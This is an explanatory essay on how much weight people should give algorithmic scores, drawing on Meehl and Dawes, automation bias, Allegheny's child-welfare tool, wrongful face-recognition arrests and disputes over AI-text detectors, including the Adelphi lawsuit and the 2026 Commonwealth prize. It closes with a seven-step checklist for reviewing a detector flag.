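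Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes a study of the grades of 162 college freshmen. The psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared the predictions of counsellors who had interviewed the students with those of a formula that used only school rank and an aptitude test. Among the men, the correlation with actual grades was 0.45 for the formula and 0.35 for the counsellors. (A correlation of 1 means that outcomes rise exactly in line with predictions, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship.) Among the women, the results were nearly equal, at 0.70 for the formula and 0.69 for the counsellors. The interviews took far more work but did not make the predictions more accurate than the formula's.

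In a later and much larger review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties. So an expert will often do about as well as a formula, but it is rarely safe to assume that she will do better. Experts did relatively worse when they had interview material, which counts against the idea that meeting the person will correct a bad score.

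The formulas don't even need optimised weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared experts with weighted sums that gave every variable equal weight. He put the variables on a common scale and used prior knowledge to decide whether a higher value of each should raise or lower the prediction. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcome.

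| What they predicted | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, by judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, by judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
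| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The second column, perhaps the most surprising, shows what happened when researchers fitted a formula to each judge's predictions and used it in the judge's place. The formula did better than the judge it was based on, presumably because it applied the judge's policy the same way every time, while the judge was sometimes tired or distracted. But formulas with random weights did about as well, so the judges' particular weights can't have added much accuracy.

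Equal weights work because the exact weights often make little difference. Suppose X and Y are uncorrelated variables, each with a variance of 1, and compare the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y. The sums have a covariance of 2 + 2 = 4 and each has a variance of 5, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. They therefore rank people in much the same order despite their different weights.

Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what information to consider but bad at combining it. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, expert doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the disease's overall severity. These overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

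This is a serious objection to telling a lecturer or a judge to distrust a score, but it has two limits. The first is that a formula can beat an expert and still leave most of the variation in outcomes unexplained. The correlation of 0.48 in the fourth row means that the formula accounts for only 23% of the variation in the ratings (0.48 squared). The admissions committee's judgements accounted for under 4%, although that figure rests on only 23 students. A university would be right to rank applicants by the formula, but it should not claim to know how any one of them would have turned out.

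Another limit is that the finding Dawes states covers only cases where the expert and the formula use the same information. He knows of no study in which expert judgement beat a formula "when both are based on the same codable input variables", but a reviewer often has information that the formula never received.

### The professor with the broken leg

Meehl gave the standard example, in which a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because the injury will keep him from going and broken legs are too rare for the formula to include.

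A lecturer reviewing an AI detector's score might have a file history showing a student's essay growing over three weeks, or a registry record showing that she submitted it before the chatbot in question existed. Someone can verify either fact, the detector did not have it, and it would change the answer whatever the score was. A feeling that the essay "doesn't read like AI" meets none of these conditions. The score already takes the wording into account, and it is probably based on far more human and machine prose than the lecturer has compared.

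People often think they have found an exception when they haven't. Suppose a score is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and that in 20 of the 200 it gets wrong, the reviewer knows a decisive fact. If she overrules the score only in those 20, the total rises to 820. But suppose she also overrules it in 100 cases that merely strike her as unusual, and the score was right in 80 of them. She then fixes 20 more errors but makes 80 new ones, which leaves 760 cases right, 40 fewer than the score alone.

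In general, if she reverses a share q of all verdicts and the score was right in a share a of the ones she reversed, accuracy changes by

q × (1 − 2a)

Human review improves on the score only when the score is wrong in more than half of the cases the reviewer overrules. She can achieve this without being better than the score overall, if she is good at picking the cases in which it fails.

People overrate their own judgement for several reasons. Dawes points out that they remember the striking exception to a formula and forget the many cases that fitted it. Some judgements are also self-fulfilling, as when a waiter who expects a poor tip gives the table less attention and so gets one. Dawes also recalls a hospital that stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made "obvious errors", although he knew of no clinician who had been shown to do better. People could see the formula's errors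 because it gave a definite answer every time, but nobody recorded the clinicians' errors.

The sum above counts every error equally, which a misconduct panel shouldn't do. Suppose a false accusation is 20 times as bad as a missed case, and a panel cancels ten flags, nine of them correct. The panel has made the verdicts less accurate, but it has prevented a harm of 20 and caused a harm of 9. A reviewer who can only cancel accusations may therefore do good even when she is a worse judge of authorship than the detector. A reviewer who looks for guilt among the essays the detector passed is harder to defend.

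### Following the score too readily

Research on automated aids has also found the opposite fault, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence should have prevailed. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not raise an alarm, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

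In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all ten practice images but wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated most of the images that had wrong suggestions.

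The suggestions in this study were wrong far more often than a good product's would be, and no patient was waiting for the result. Readers may be more careful with real cases, but they may also be less careful, because someone who has seen a tool be right 500 times in a row has little reason to look closely at the next case.

People can also rely on a score too little. After seeing a formula make a mistake, they often stop using it even when it still outperforms them, which researchers call algorithm aversion. So knowing that a person reviewed a score is little help in judging whether she relied on it too much or too little.

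### A fault in a child-welfare score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to examine what experienced staff do when a child may be in danger, which is hard to study by experiment. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving these workers a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from public records about the family. If the part of the score that predicted removal from home reached 18, the screen displayed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn the report down.

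Some of the scores were wrong because database queries sometimes returned zero when the family did have a record, for instance of past contact with the welfare system. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared both sets of scores with what the workers did. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

The workers paid attention to the tool. Among the cases that deserved a mandatory label, they screened in 58% before the county introduced the tool and 71% afterwards, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at around 45%. Yet their decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. Where the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher, and only about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the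 families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that band, so the workers' suspicions seem to have been well founded.

Workers were less good at resisting false alarms. They screened in 66% of all cases with a mandatory label and 57% of those labelled by mistake. The nine-point difference is evidence that they noticed something was wrong, but they still sent an investigator to most of the wrongly labelled families. Some of those visits may have been justified, since a family with a score below 18 can still warrant a visit. There was no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates further down the scale.

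The result does not establish that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. In the study, a wrong score is one that differs from what the tool should have displayed, not one that fails to match what happened to the child. The workers also may not have detected any errors. They had listened to the call and could open the records that the tool had misread, so they may have reached their own view and given the score some weight. They had also learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after its introduction would do as well. The result is no less useful to an employer, because the workers caught errors by having the original records and knowing how to read them, and an employer can arrange for both.

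### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. But people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, person or AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Both results can hold because the AI was often better than the person it helped. Some of the 0.23 may be due to chance, because picking the better of two measured averages favours whichever happened to come out high. Chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

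The effect of combining people and AI depended on which performed better alone, and this matters more for reviewers than the average. When people were better, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same set-up for different tasks.

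| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews seemed poor at this, while people who were good at identifying birds could tell which suggestions to reject. Both results fit the hypothesis, but two tasks can't establish it. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they studied, as is also the case when universities and courts use scores. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to the results.

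The systems in those experiments are now old. In October 2026 the same team published an update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covering 420 papers on generative AI, hardly any of which were in the earlier review. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on much less data, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. In the update, unlike the earlier review, people gained more from AI that gave an explanation.

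The update is weaker confirmation than the number of papers suggests. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. The update also leaves out simple classifiers, so it doesn't directly test how people work with a detector's score or a risk score. It does rule out the idea that the 2024 losses came from clumsy old software and would disappear with better models.

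These averages suggest dividing the work between the lecturer and the detector. A good current detector is probably better than she is at judging whether an essay's wording came from a language model, and the hotel reviews suggest that overriding it on intuition could make the result less accurate. But she can find out things the detector has no access to when deciding whether the student broke a rule. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they stress that this is a correlation across studies and does not prove that dividing the work caused the better results.

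### How a lead becomes an arrest

Police use of face recognition shows what can happen when reviewers have the authority to disagree but no independent information. In the usual procedure, according to Nathan Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), police compare an image of an unknown suspect with a large database of photographs. The program turns each face into a list of numbers and computes a similarity score, which measures how close two lists are. It then returns a candidate list, with the most similar faces at the top.

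A candidate list is a ranking, so someone normally comes first even if the culprit isn't in the database. A bigger database is also more likely to include an innocent person who closely resembles the culprit, just as a forensic test matches more innocent people in a bigger city.

The best-documented case is Robert Williams's in Detroit, which Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times's *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020). In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop. An examiner with the Michigan State Police searched a photo database using a blurred still from the shop's security video, and the results included Williams's driving-licence photograph. He was only ninth on the list of results, as later emerged in his lawsuit. The examiner's report carried a warning in capital letters that the result was an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest.

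Detroit police then showed Williams's photograph and five others to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had never seen the thief in person and had only watched the same security video that the program had used for its search. Biometric Update reports that police arrested Williams in January 2020 on the basis of her identification, handcuffing him in front of his family. They held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

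The computer match and the eyewitness identification were both opinions about one blurred picture, although on paper they were two pieces of evidence. Even a witness who had been in the shop would have added less than it seems. To take an invented example, suppose that after the search the odds that the suspect is guilty are 1 to 9. In an ordinary line-up, a witness might pick out the culprit 60% of the time and an innocent suspect 5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 12. That would raise the probability of guilt from 10% to 57%. But a program picked this suspect out of millions because he looks like the man in the picture, so the witness might choose him 40% of the time even if he is innocent. The likelihood ratio is then 60/40, or 1.5, and the probability of guilt rises only to 14%.

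Williams's case is one of several. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* (June 2026) reports that Robert Dillon was the fifteenth person in the United States to be wrongfully arrested after a face-recognition match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine such arrests as of March 2026. The total varies by source and includes only cases that became public. It can't be converted into an error rate because the number of searches is unknown.

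The ACLU of Georgia describes the arrest of a woman who lost her job and was still trying to recover five years later. According to the AI Incident Database, Christopher Gatlin spent over 16 months in a Missouri jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. The database entry summarises a Washington Post investigation into police forces that allegedly relied on matches without enough corroboration.

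Most of those arrested have been Black, and the ACLU blames biased algorithms. Biometric Update notes that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups in official tests, and puts more of the blame on police bias and bad procedure. Better algorithms should reduce the number of false leads, but they would not have shown the Detroit detectives that their witness was working from the same video.

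Under Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams, its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a match, or on a match followed by a line-up. They must also have independent evidence. OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that the city's searches have fallen by 91% since 2023. That drop doesn't show whether officers now judge the remaining matches any better, but the new rule addresses the mistake that led to Williams's arrest.

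### Oversight as an excuse

A warning in capital letters did not help Williams, but it allowed everyone who handled the case before the detective to say that the detective had made the decision. The legal scholar Ben Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this problem is general. He examined 41 policies, some of them laws, that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and found two flaws.

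Policies that require human oversight assume that people can catch an algorithm's errors and biases, but Green judges that the vast majority of research shows they can't do so reliably. If oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a tool it would otherwise have had to reject by saying that a person will make the final decision. When the tool does harm, the vendor and the agency can blame the caseworker who approved its output, even though she was never in a position to prevent the harm.

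Green's remedy would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the algorithm.

The Allegheny study shows that human oversight can work, since the workers corrected many of the tool's errors. It does not refute Green's claim, which is about policies that take oversight for granted, because the Allegheny workers had advantages that few policies guarantee. An agency that wanted to copy the county could cite the study as the kind of evidence Green asks for.

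Defenders of oversight can also argue that it has purposes other than accuracy. A person who loses a benefit or a university place may be owed an explanation from an official who can change the decision, even one who predicts no better than the formula. This seems right, but it makes the second flaw more serious, because an official who can't explain the score and never departs from it doesn't make the decision more accurate or give the person a hearing.

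A third reply is that removing the reviewer could be worse. Green doesn't propose that, and the evidence doesn't support it in every case. Full automation would have sent an investigator to every family that Allegheny's tool mislabelled, instead of 57% of them. Washington State's hearing board rejected cases that rested on a detector's result alone, because it had the power to reject them and a rule for when to use it.

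### What a reviewer needs

The successes and failures above differ mainly in what the reviewer had to work with, especially information. The call workers had the records and the call itself, while the Detroit witness had only the picture that produced the match. If a reviewer could not have found anything that would have changed her mind, her agreement adds no evidence to the score, so this is worth checking before relying on a review.

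Reviewers also need enough time to examine each case. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice. In the earlier example based on Washington State's figures, the detector would flag about 8,100 assessments in a term if 5% of the work were machine-written. Spending half an hour on each would take about 4,050 hours. If a university can't pay for that time, its reviewers will do little more than sign off on the flags. It would do better to raise the threshold until the tool produces only as many flags as its staff can examine properly.

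Human review also depends on whether reviewers have the authority to disagree with the score. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to turn down "mandatory" cases, and they still turned down a third of them. If staff must defend in writing every decision that departs from the score but none that follows it, they will learn to follow it, because a mistake made with the score is easier to excuse. Requiring reasons for both kinds of decision would remove that incentive but take more time.

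Feedback is the hardest to supply. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but a lecturer who lets a student off seldom learns who wrote the essay, and a county may never hear again about a family it didn't visit. Dawes recommends that clinicians record their predictions before the outcome is known, so that they can recall their failures as easily as their successes. A university could likewise record the flags its reviewers overrule. If drafts or students' confessions later show who wrote the essay in even 50 of these cases, the university can count how often the detector was right. That share is the *a* in the formula for whether its reviewers are helping.

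## Checks to make before acting on a score

A reviewer with enough time, authority and information still has to know what to look for. The table lists seven checks in order, so that the reviewer can find a problem with the score itself before anyone spends an hour questioning a student about it.

| Check | Question it answers | Evidence that would satisfy it | What to do if there is none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
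| 1. Meaning | What does the number claim to measure, and is that what the rule forbids? | The developer's definition of the score, read next to the rule | Use the flag only as a reason to read the essay again |
| 2. Validation | How often is the classifier wrong on cases like this one? | A test of the same version and threshold on known cases of the same kind | Assume a cautious error rate from the nearest test, or keep the flag out of any formal case |
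| 3. Probability | How likely is it that the flag is right? | The lowest and highest plausible base rates, and the probability for each | Work out the base rate that a penalty would require, and ask whether anyone can defend it |
| 4. Independent evidence | Does anything besides the wording point the same way? | Drafts, file history, checks on sources | Impose no penalty |
| 5. Costs | How bad is each mistake, and can anyone undo it? | A comparison that the institution wrote down before the case arose | Choose a step that someone can reverse |
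| 6. The person's account | Is there an explanation that the classifier could not take into account? | A reply from the person, who has seen the score and the other evidence | Wait until the person has had a fair chance to reply |
| 7. Record and appeal | Could someone else find and correct a mistake? | Written reasons, and an appeal to a person who took no part in the decision | Postpone the penalty until both exist |

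A university can make the first two checks once for each detector, the third once for each course and the fifth once for each type of penalty. It needs to make the other three for every case.

### The score, the test and the base rate

Sometimes the first check shows that a flag has almost no value. Suppose a course lets students polish their prose with a chatbot but forbids them to have it write the essay, and a student says she only polished. In the experiment by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged 97% of the new abstracts that a chatbot had written from older articles and 64% of those it had refined. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 97/64, or about 1.5, for deciding whether the chatbot wrote this student's essay or only polished it. The ratio is the same however rarely the detector flags unaided prose.

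An archive can supply the known cases for the second check. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles that three national newspapers had published before December 2022. It flagged five, a false-positive rate of 0.10% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.23%). Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but anyone with access to the archives could repeat the test. An opinion editor at one of those papers could use the figure for Pangram 2.0, the version tested, but a lecturer checking lab reports with a later version couldn't.

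The third check needs a range of base rates, which surveys can help to set. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, by Do, the founder of an education-technology company, cites a British survey in which 12% of undergraduates said in 2026 that they put AI-generated text straight into their submissions, up from 3% in 2024. Because the survey counts a student who did this once the same as one who does it every week, the share of essays could be well below 12%, or above it if many students didn't admit it. For an ordinary course, 5% to 20% seems a defensible range. The paper also recommends that universities publish the false-positive rate they assume and interpret it in light of their own number of submissions and share of international students.

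### What a second flag adds

A lecturer who runs a flagged essay through a second detector can become overconfident if she multiplies the two likelihood ratios. If each detector has a ratio of 90 and both flag the essay, the product is 8,100, which would make almost any accusation look safe.

The multiplication is correct only if the detectors' errors are independent given the truth. Among human-written essays, a false flag from the first detector must not make a false flag from the second any more likely, and the same must hold for misses among machine-written ones. The general rule is

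LR(both) = LR(first) × P(second flags | M, first flagged) / P(second flags | H, first flagged)

where LR is the likelihood ratio and M and H again stand for machine and human authorship. The table applies it to two detectors that each have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In the first three rows, the second detector catches 90% of the machine-written essays that the first one caught. In the last row it is the same detector run twice.

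| Share of the first detector's false flags that the second repeats | Likelihood ratio of two flags | Flags right if 5% of essays are machine-written | Flags right if 0.5% are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (independent errors) | 8,100 | 99.8% | 98% |
| 10% | 810 | 98% | 80% |
| 50% | 162 | 90% | 45% |
| 100% (the same detector) | 90 | 83% | 31% |

If the second detector repeats half of the first one's mistakes, its flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8.

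There is good evidence that the detectors of 2023 shared their errors. Liang and colleagues tested seven, which wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native writers. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, whereas with independent errors they would all have flagged at most about three (0.61⁷, or 3%, of the 91).

Most of the evidence on newer detectors is about how well they agree with each other. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that Pangram had labelled AI, counting GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI.

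| | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI or mixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram: human | 490 | 10 |
| Pangram: AI | 108 | 392 |

The two detectors gave the same label to 882 of the 1,000 articles. Because Pangram's labels were split evenly, a detector that assigned labels at random would have matched them half the time. Cohen's kappa measures the share of the possible improvement over chance that a pair achieves. Here it is (0.882 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.764, which is usually considered substantial agreement.

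Nearly all the disagreements between Pangram and GPTZero were over articles that Pangram labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. GPTZero agreed with 98% of Pangram's "human" verdicts but only 78% of its "AI" verdicts. A lecturer who checks Pangram's flags with GPTZero could therefore get a different verdict on about one in five. Russell and colleagues think the two detectors probably treat partly machine-written text differently.

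The agreement also depends on the even split. In the full collection of 186,507 articles, Pangram labelled 91% human and 5% AI, and the rest mixed. If GPTZero behaved there as it did in the sample, and the mixed articles are left out, Pangram would have labelled about 31% of the articles GPTZero flagged as human. In the balanced sample the figure was 2.5%. (The 31% rests on only ten articles, so it is rough.)

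None of this shows whether the two detectors' errors are independent, because nobody knows who wrote the articles. The detectors would agree on most articles if both were accurate and their errors were unrelated, but also if they made the same mistakes. The 392 articles that both labelled AI could all be machine-written, or could include some human articles that both misclassified, and the table would look the same.

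Testing for independence requires running both detectors on texts known to be written by people and counting how often both wrongly flag the same one. This takes a lot of text. If each detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human documents and the errors are independent, we would expect 0.01 joint false flags in 10,000 documents. Even one joint false flag would be strong evidence that the detectors share errors.

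Desai and colleagues recently found that leading general-purpose models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of 1,000 new articles. When asked to explain their verdicts on other texts, models largely cited the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, though they agreed less on which piece had been decisive. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict. But if detectors do rely on the same features of the prose, they could all flag the writing of a person whose natural style has those features.

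### Drafts, file histories and conversations

Evidence of how the essay was made doesn't depend on the wording, but it can still mislead.

An early draft with a different argument or an abandoned section suggests that the student developed the essay herself. But a chatbot can produce a clumsy draft on request, and some honest students have no drafts to show because they write in one sitting or delete what they don't need. A draft that she sent to a tutor two weeks before the deadline is stronger evidence than one that turns up after the accusation, because she couldn't have written it to defend herself.

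Version history records when text entered a file. A file that grew over nine days, with deletions and returns to earlier paragraphs, is hard to explain if a chatbot wrote the essay in a minute. But a patient cheat can retype a chatbot's essay from another screen. An honest student who dictates, or pastes in text written in another program, leaves a history that looks suspicious.

A lecturer can ask a student to explain why she chose an example or what a source argues. This tests whether the student understands the essay, which is close to what the lecturer wanted to know. But a student could prepare by studying a chatbot's essay the night before, and an honest student may answer badly because she is nervous, speaks weak English or has forgotten the details. The lecturer may also mistake an ordinary pause for evasion because she has seen "100% AI". If a colleague who doesn't know the score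 holds the conversation, the score can't influence how she judges the answers.

The lecturer can also check the essay's facts and sources. Russell and colleagues manually reviewed 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one invented or false claim, such as a fabricated quotation, in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones. If those labels were right and student essays were similar, finding such a claim would have a likelihood ratio of about 8 in favour of AI. Finding none would be much weaker evidence, with a ratio of 59/95, or about 0.6. But students misquote sources more often than newspapers do, so 8 is probably too high for a classroom.

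### *Newby v. Adelphi*

The Adelphi University case shows how an institution can have rules for several of these checks and still fail to make them. In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, submitted an essay that a tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with. His professor gave it a zero. After meeting Newby, the professor reported him the same day for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby denied that AI had written the essay and submitted results from two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, which his parents had run. Both gave a 0% chance of AI writing.

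How much those two clean results count depends on how often the tools miss machine-written text. Suppose Turnitin's flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, the other two tools rarely flag human prose, and all the errors are independent. If each of the other tools misses half of all machine-written essays, the three results together have a likelihood ratio of about 23, which is still fairly strong evidence against the student. If each misses only 10%, the ratio is about 0.9, and the three results together are almost no evidence either way.

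On 3 December the university's academic integrity officer told Newby that the professor had found him responsible, and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day the professor emailed Newby that he had been "under the impression" that the officer's team would make its own decision, and encouraged him to object again. The professor apparently thought he had passed on a suspicion, but the officer had treated his report as a finding. Newby appealed on 5 December. Two days later the same officer refused the appeal, writing that a group of faculty had reviewed the evidence and considered it sufficient.

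When a student challenges a private university's discipline, a New York court asks only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules substantially. In January 2026 the Supreme Court, Nassau County, annulled the violation and the refusal of the appeal for several reasons:

- The professor's email undermined the strength and substance of the accusation on which both decisions rested.
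- The university had not given Newby the chance to consult an adviser of his choice, which its code of conduct promised.
- The officer had not considered the results from the other two detectors, although the code required findings to rest on a preponderance of the relevant information.
- The officer who issued the decision also handled the appeal, which deprived the right of appeal of its meaning.

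The court did not rule on how accurate Turnitin's detector is or on who wrote the essay. A university that relied on the same score but weighed the student's evidence and followed its own procedures might have won. The law firm LCW concludes from the case that an appeal should go to someone who was not involved in the original decision.

The penalty was mild, but it took Newby 14 months and a lawsuit to clear his record. An institution that counts on appeals to correct its mistakes should include that delay in the cost of a false accusation. Let C be the cost of a wrongful penalty that nobody corrects, s the share that an appeal corrects, and k the share of the harm that remains after a successful appeal. The expected cost is then

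C × (1 − s + sk)

Suppose a wrongful penalty does 20 times as much harm as a missed case, and appeals correct half of all wrongful penalties but leave a quarter of the harm in those cases. The average harm of a wrongful penalty then falls from 20 to 12.5 times that of a missed case, which lowers the probability needed for a penalty from 95% to about 93%. A decent appeal system is worth having for the people it helps, but it gives a university little reason to accept weaker evidence.

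### The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

Adelphi relied on a detector and neglected other evidence, while the organisers of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize considered only evidence other than detector scores.

In May 2026 the magazine Granta published the prize's five regional winners, chosen from more than 7,800 entries. Readers then questioned whether a person had written "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, and reported that Pangram rated it 100% AI-generated. According to The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’ wins Commonwealth Short* (2026), Pangram also flagged two other regional winners, one of them only in part. Nazir denied the allegations. He told The Observer that he dictates almost all his writing to his phone because a health condition makes it hard to work at a desk.

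Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, asked the chatbot Claude about the story, and it answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review*, 2026). In *Rausing Statement* (2026), she left open whether the judges had rewarded AI plagiarism and thought that nobody might ever know.

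The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, does not put entries through AI checkers. Its director-general, Farook, explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) that entries are unpublished, so uploading them raises questions of consent and ownership, and that all the shortlisted writers had said they used no AI. The Foundation then spent a month holding detailed discussions with the regional winners, examining drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulting the judges. In June, Farook announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Nazir won the overall prize on 30 June. Granta ended its external publishing partnerships, and the Foundation later postponed the opening of the 2027 prize to January to review its rules, according to The Indian Express' *AI scandal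 fallout* (2026).

The detector had some local validation. ABP Live's *The Story That May Have Been Written By ChatGPT Just Won A* (2026) reports that a Pangram scientist ran it for The Atlantic on 75 regional winners, five from each year since 2012, and it flagged none from before 2025. Because the 55 winners from 2012 to 2022 predate ChatGPT, the lack of flags among them suggests a false-positive rate of at most about 5% for prize-winning stories of that period. This limit may not hold for dictated prose or current writing. Claude's answer adds little to Pangram's flag, because both judged the same text and could have responded to the same features.

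The Foundation examined the right kind of evidence, since drafts and notes can show how a story came about. But Farook's statement only lists the types of material and doesn't describe their contents, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was. The concern about consent was also weaker for the winning stories by then, because Granta had already published them. A fuller report could have given the detector's result and explained why the drafts outweighed it.

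The public record does not establish how the stories were written, so the case is not a proven false positive. Anyone who states as fact that Nazir used AI is treating a flag as proof and contradicting the organisation that examined his drafts.

NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award, then came the AI* (2026) reports that the Zimbabwean winner of another award, the Caine Prize, faced similar allegations later in the year and was cleared. It adds that all the authors accused in that year's prize disputes were non-white, which has led to questions about bias. A prize that plans to use a detector should therefore test it separately on older work by writers from each region.

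### The opening essay, check by check

The lecturer from the first section has an essay that a detector marked "100% AI". Suppose the student speaks English as a second language, and the course permits spelling and grammar correction but forbids machine-written text. The numbers below are invented, except for the range of base rates.

1. **Meaning.** The detector's documentation defines the score as the share of the prose in flagged passages. The lecturer therefore doesn't read 100% as a probability, and treats the result as a flag for machine wording. The student says that she accepted some corrections from a spell-checker, which the course allows.

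2. **Validation.** The university has run this version of the detector on 300 essays from before ChatGPT, and it flagged none. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate is at most about 1%. Only 60 of those essays were by second-language writers, so for them the limit is 5%. The detector catches 90% of machine-written essays, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 90 on the first figure and 18 on the second.

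3. **Probability.** With a base rate of 5% to 20%, the lecturer gets four answers. A likelihood ratio of 18 gives a probability of 49% at the lower base rate and 82% at the higher one. A ratio of 90 gives 83% and 96%. The true false-positive rate could be lower than either limit, in which case the probability would be higher, but the university has no evidence of that for students like this one.

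4. **Independent evidence.** The file's history has the essay growing over nine days, with many deletions. The lecturer judges that about 60% of honest students would have such a history, compared with 10% of those who had a machine write the essay. Dividing the odds by six lowers the range from 49–96% to 14–79%.

5. **Costs.** The university considers a wrongful penalty 20 times as bad as a missed case, so it requires a probability of about 95%. The whole range is now below that. For a conversation it requires about 17%, and most of the range is above that, so the lecturer arranges one.

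6. **The student's account.** She explains her argument well to a colleague who hasn't seen the score. About 80% of honest students would do so. A dishonest student patient enough to fake nine days of work would probably know the essay too, so the lecturer puts the figure for her at 60%, higher than for cheats in general. The odds fall by a quarter, and the range is now 11% to 74%.

7. **Record and appeal.** The lecturer records the score, the detector's version, the file history, the conversation and her estimates. She makes no finding of misconduct and marks the essay on its merits. Because there is no penalty, the student has nothing to appeal against, but she can see the record and ask someone else to correct it.

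The student may have cheated, and a 74% chance at the top of the range is uncomfortable. But the university has already decided that it would rather miss some cases than punish students on odds like these.

The lecturer's estimates in steps 4 and 6 are judgements, because nobody has measured how often dishonest students fake a file history. Writing them down lets a colleague change them and see whether the decision changes. If a gradual history were only twice as likely from an honest student as from a dishonest one, instead of six times, the top of the range would be 89%, which is still too low for a penalty.

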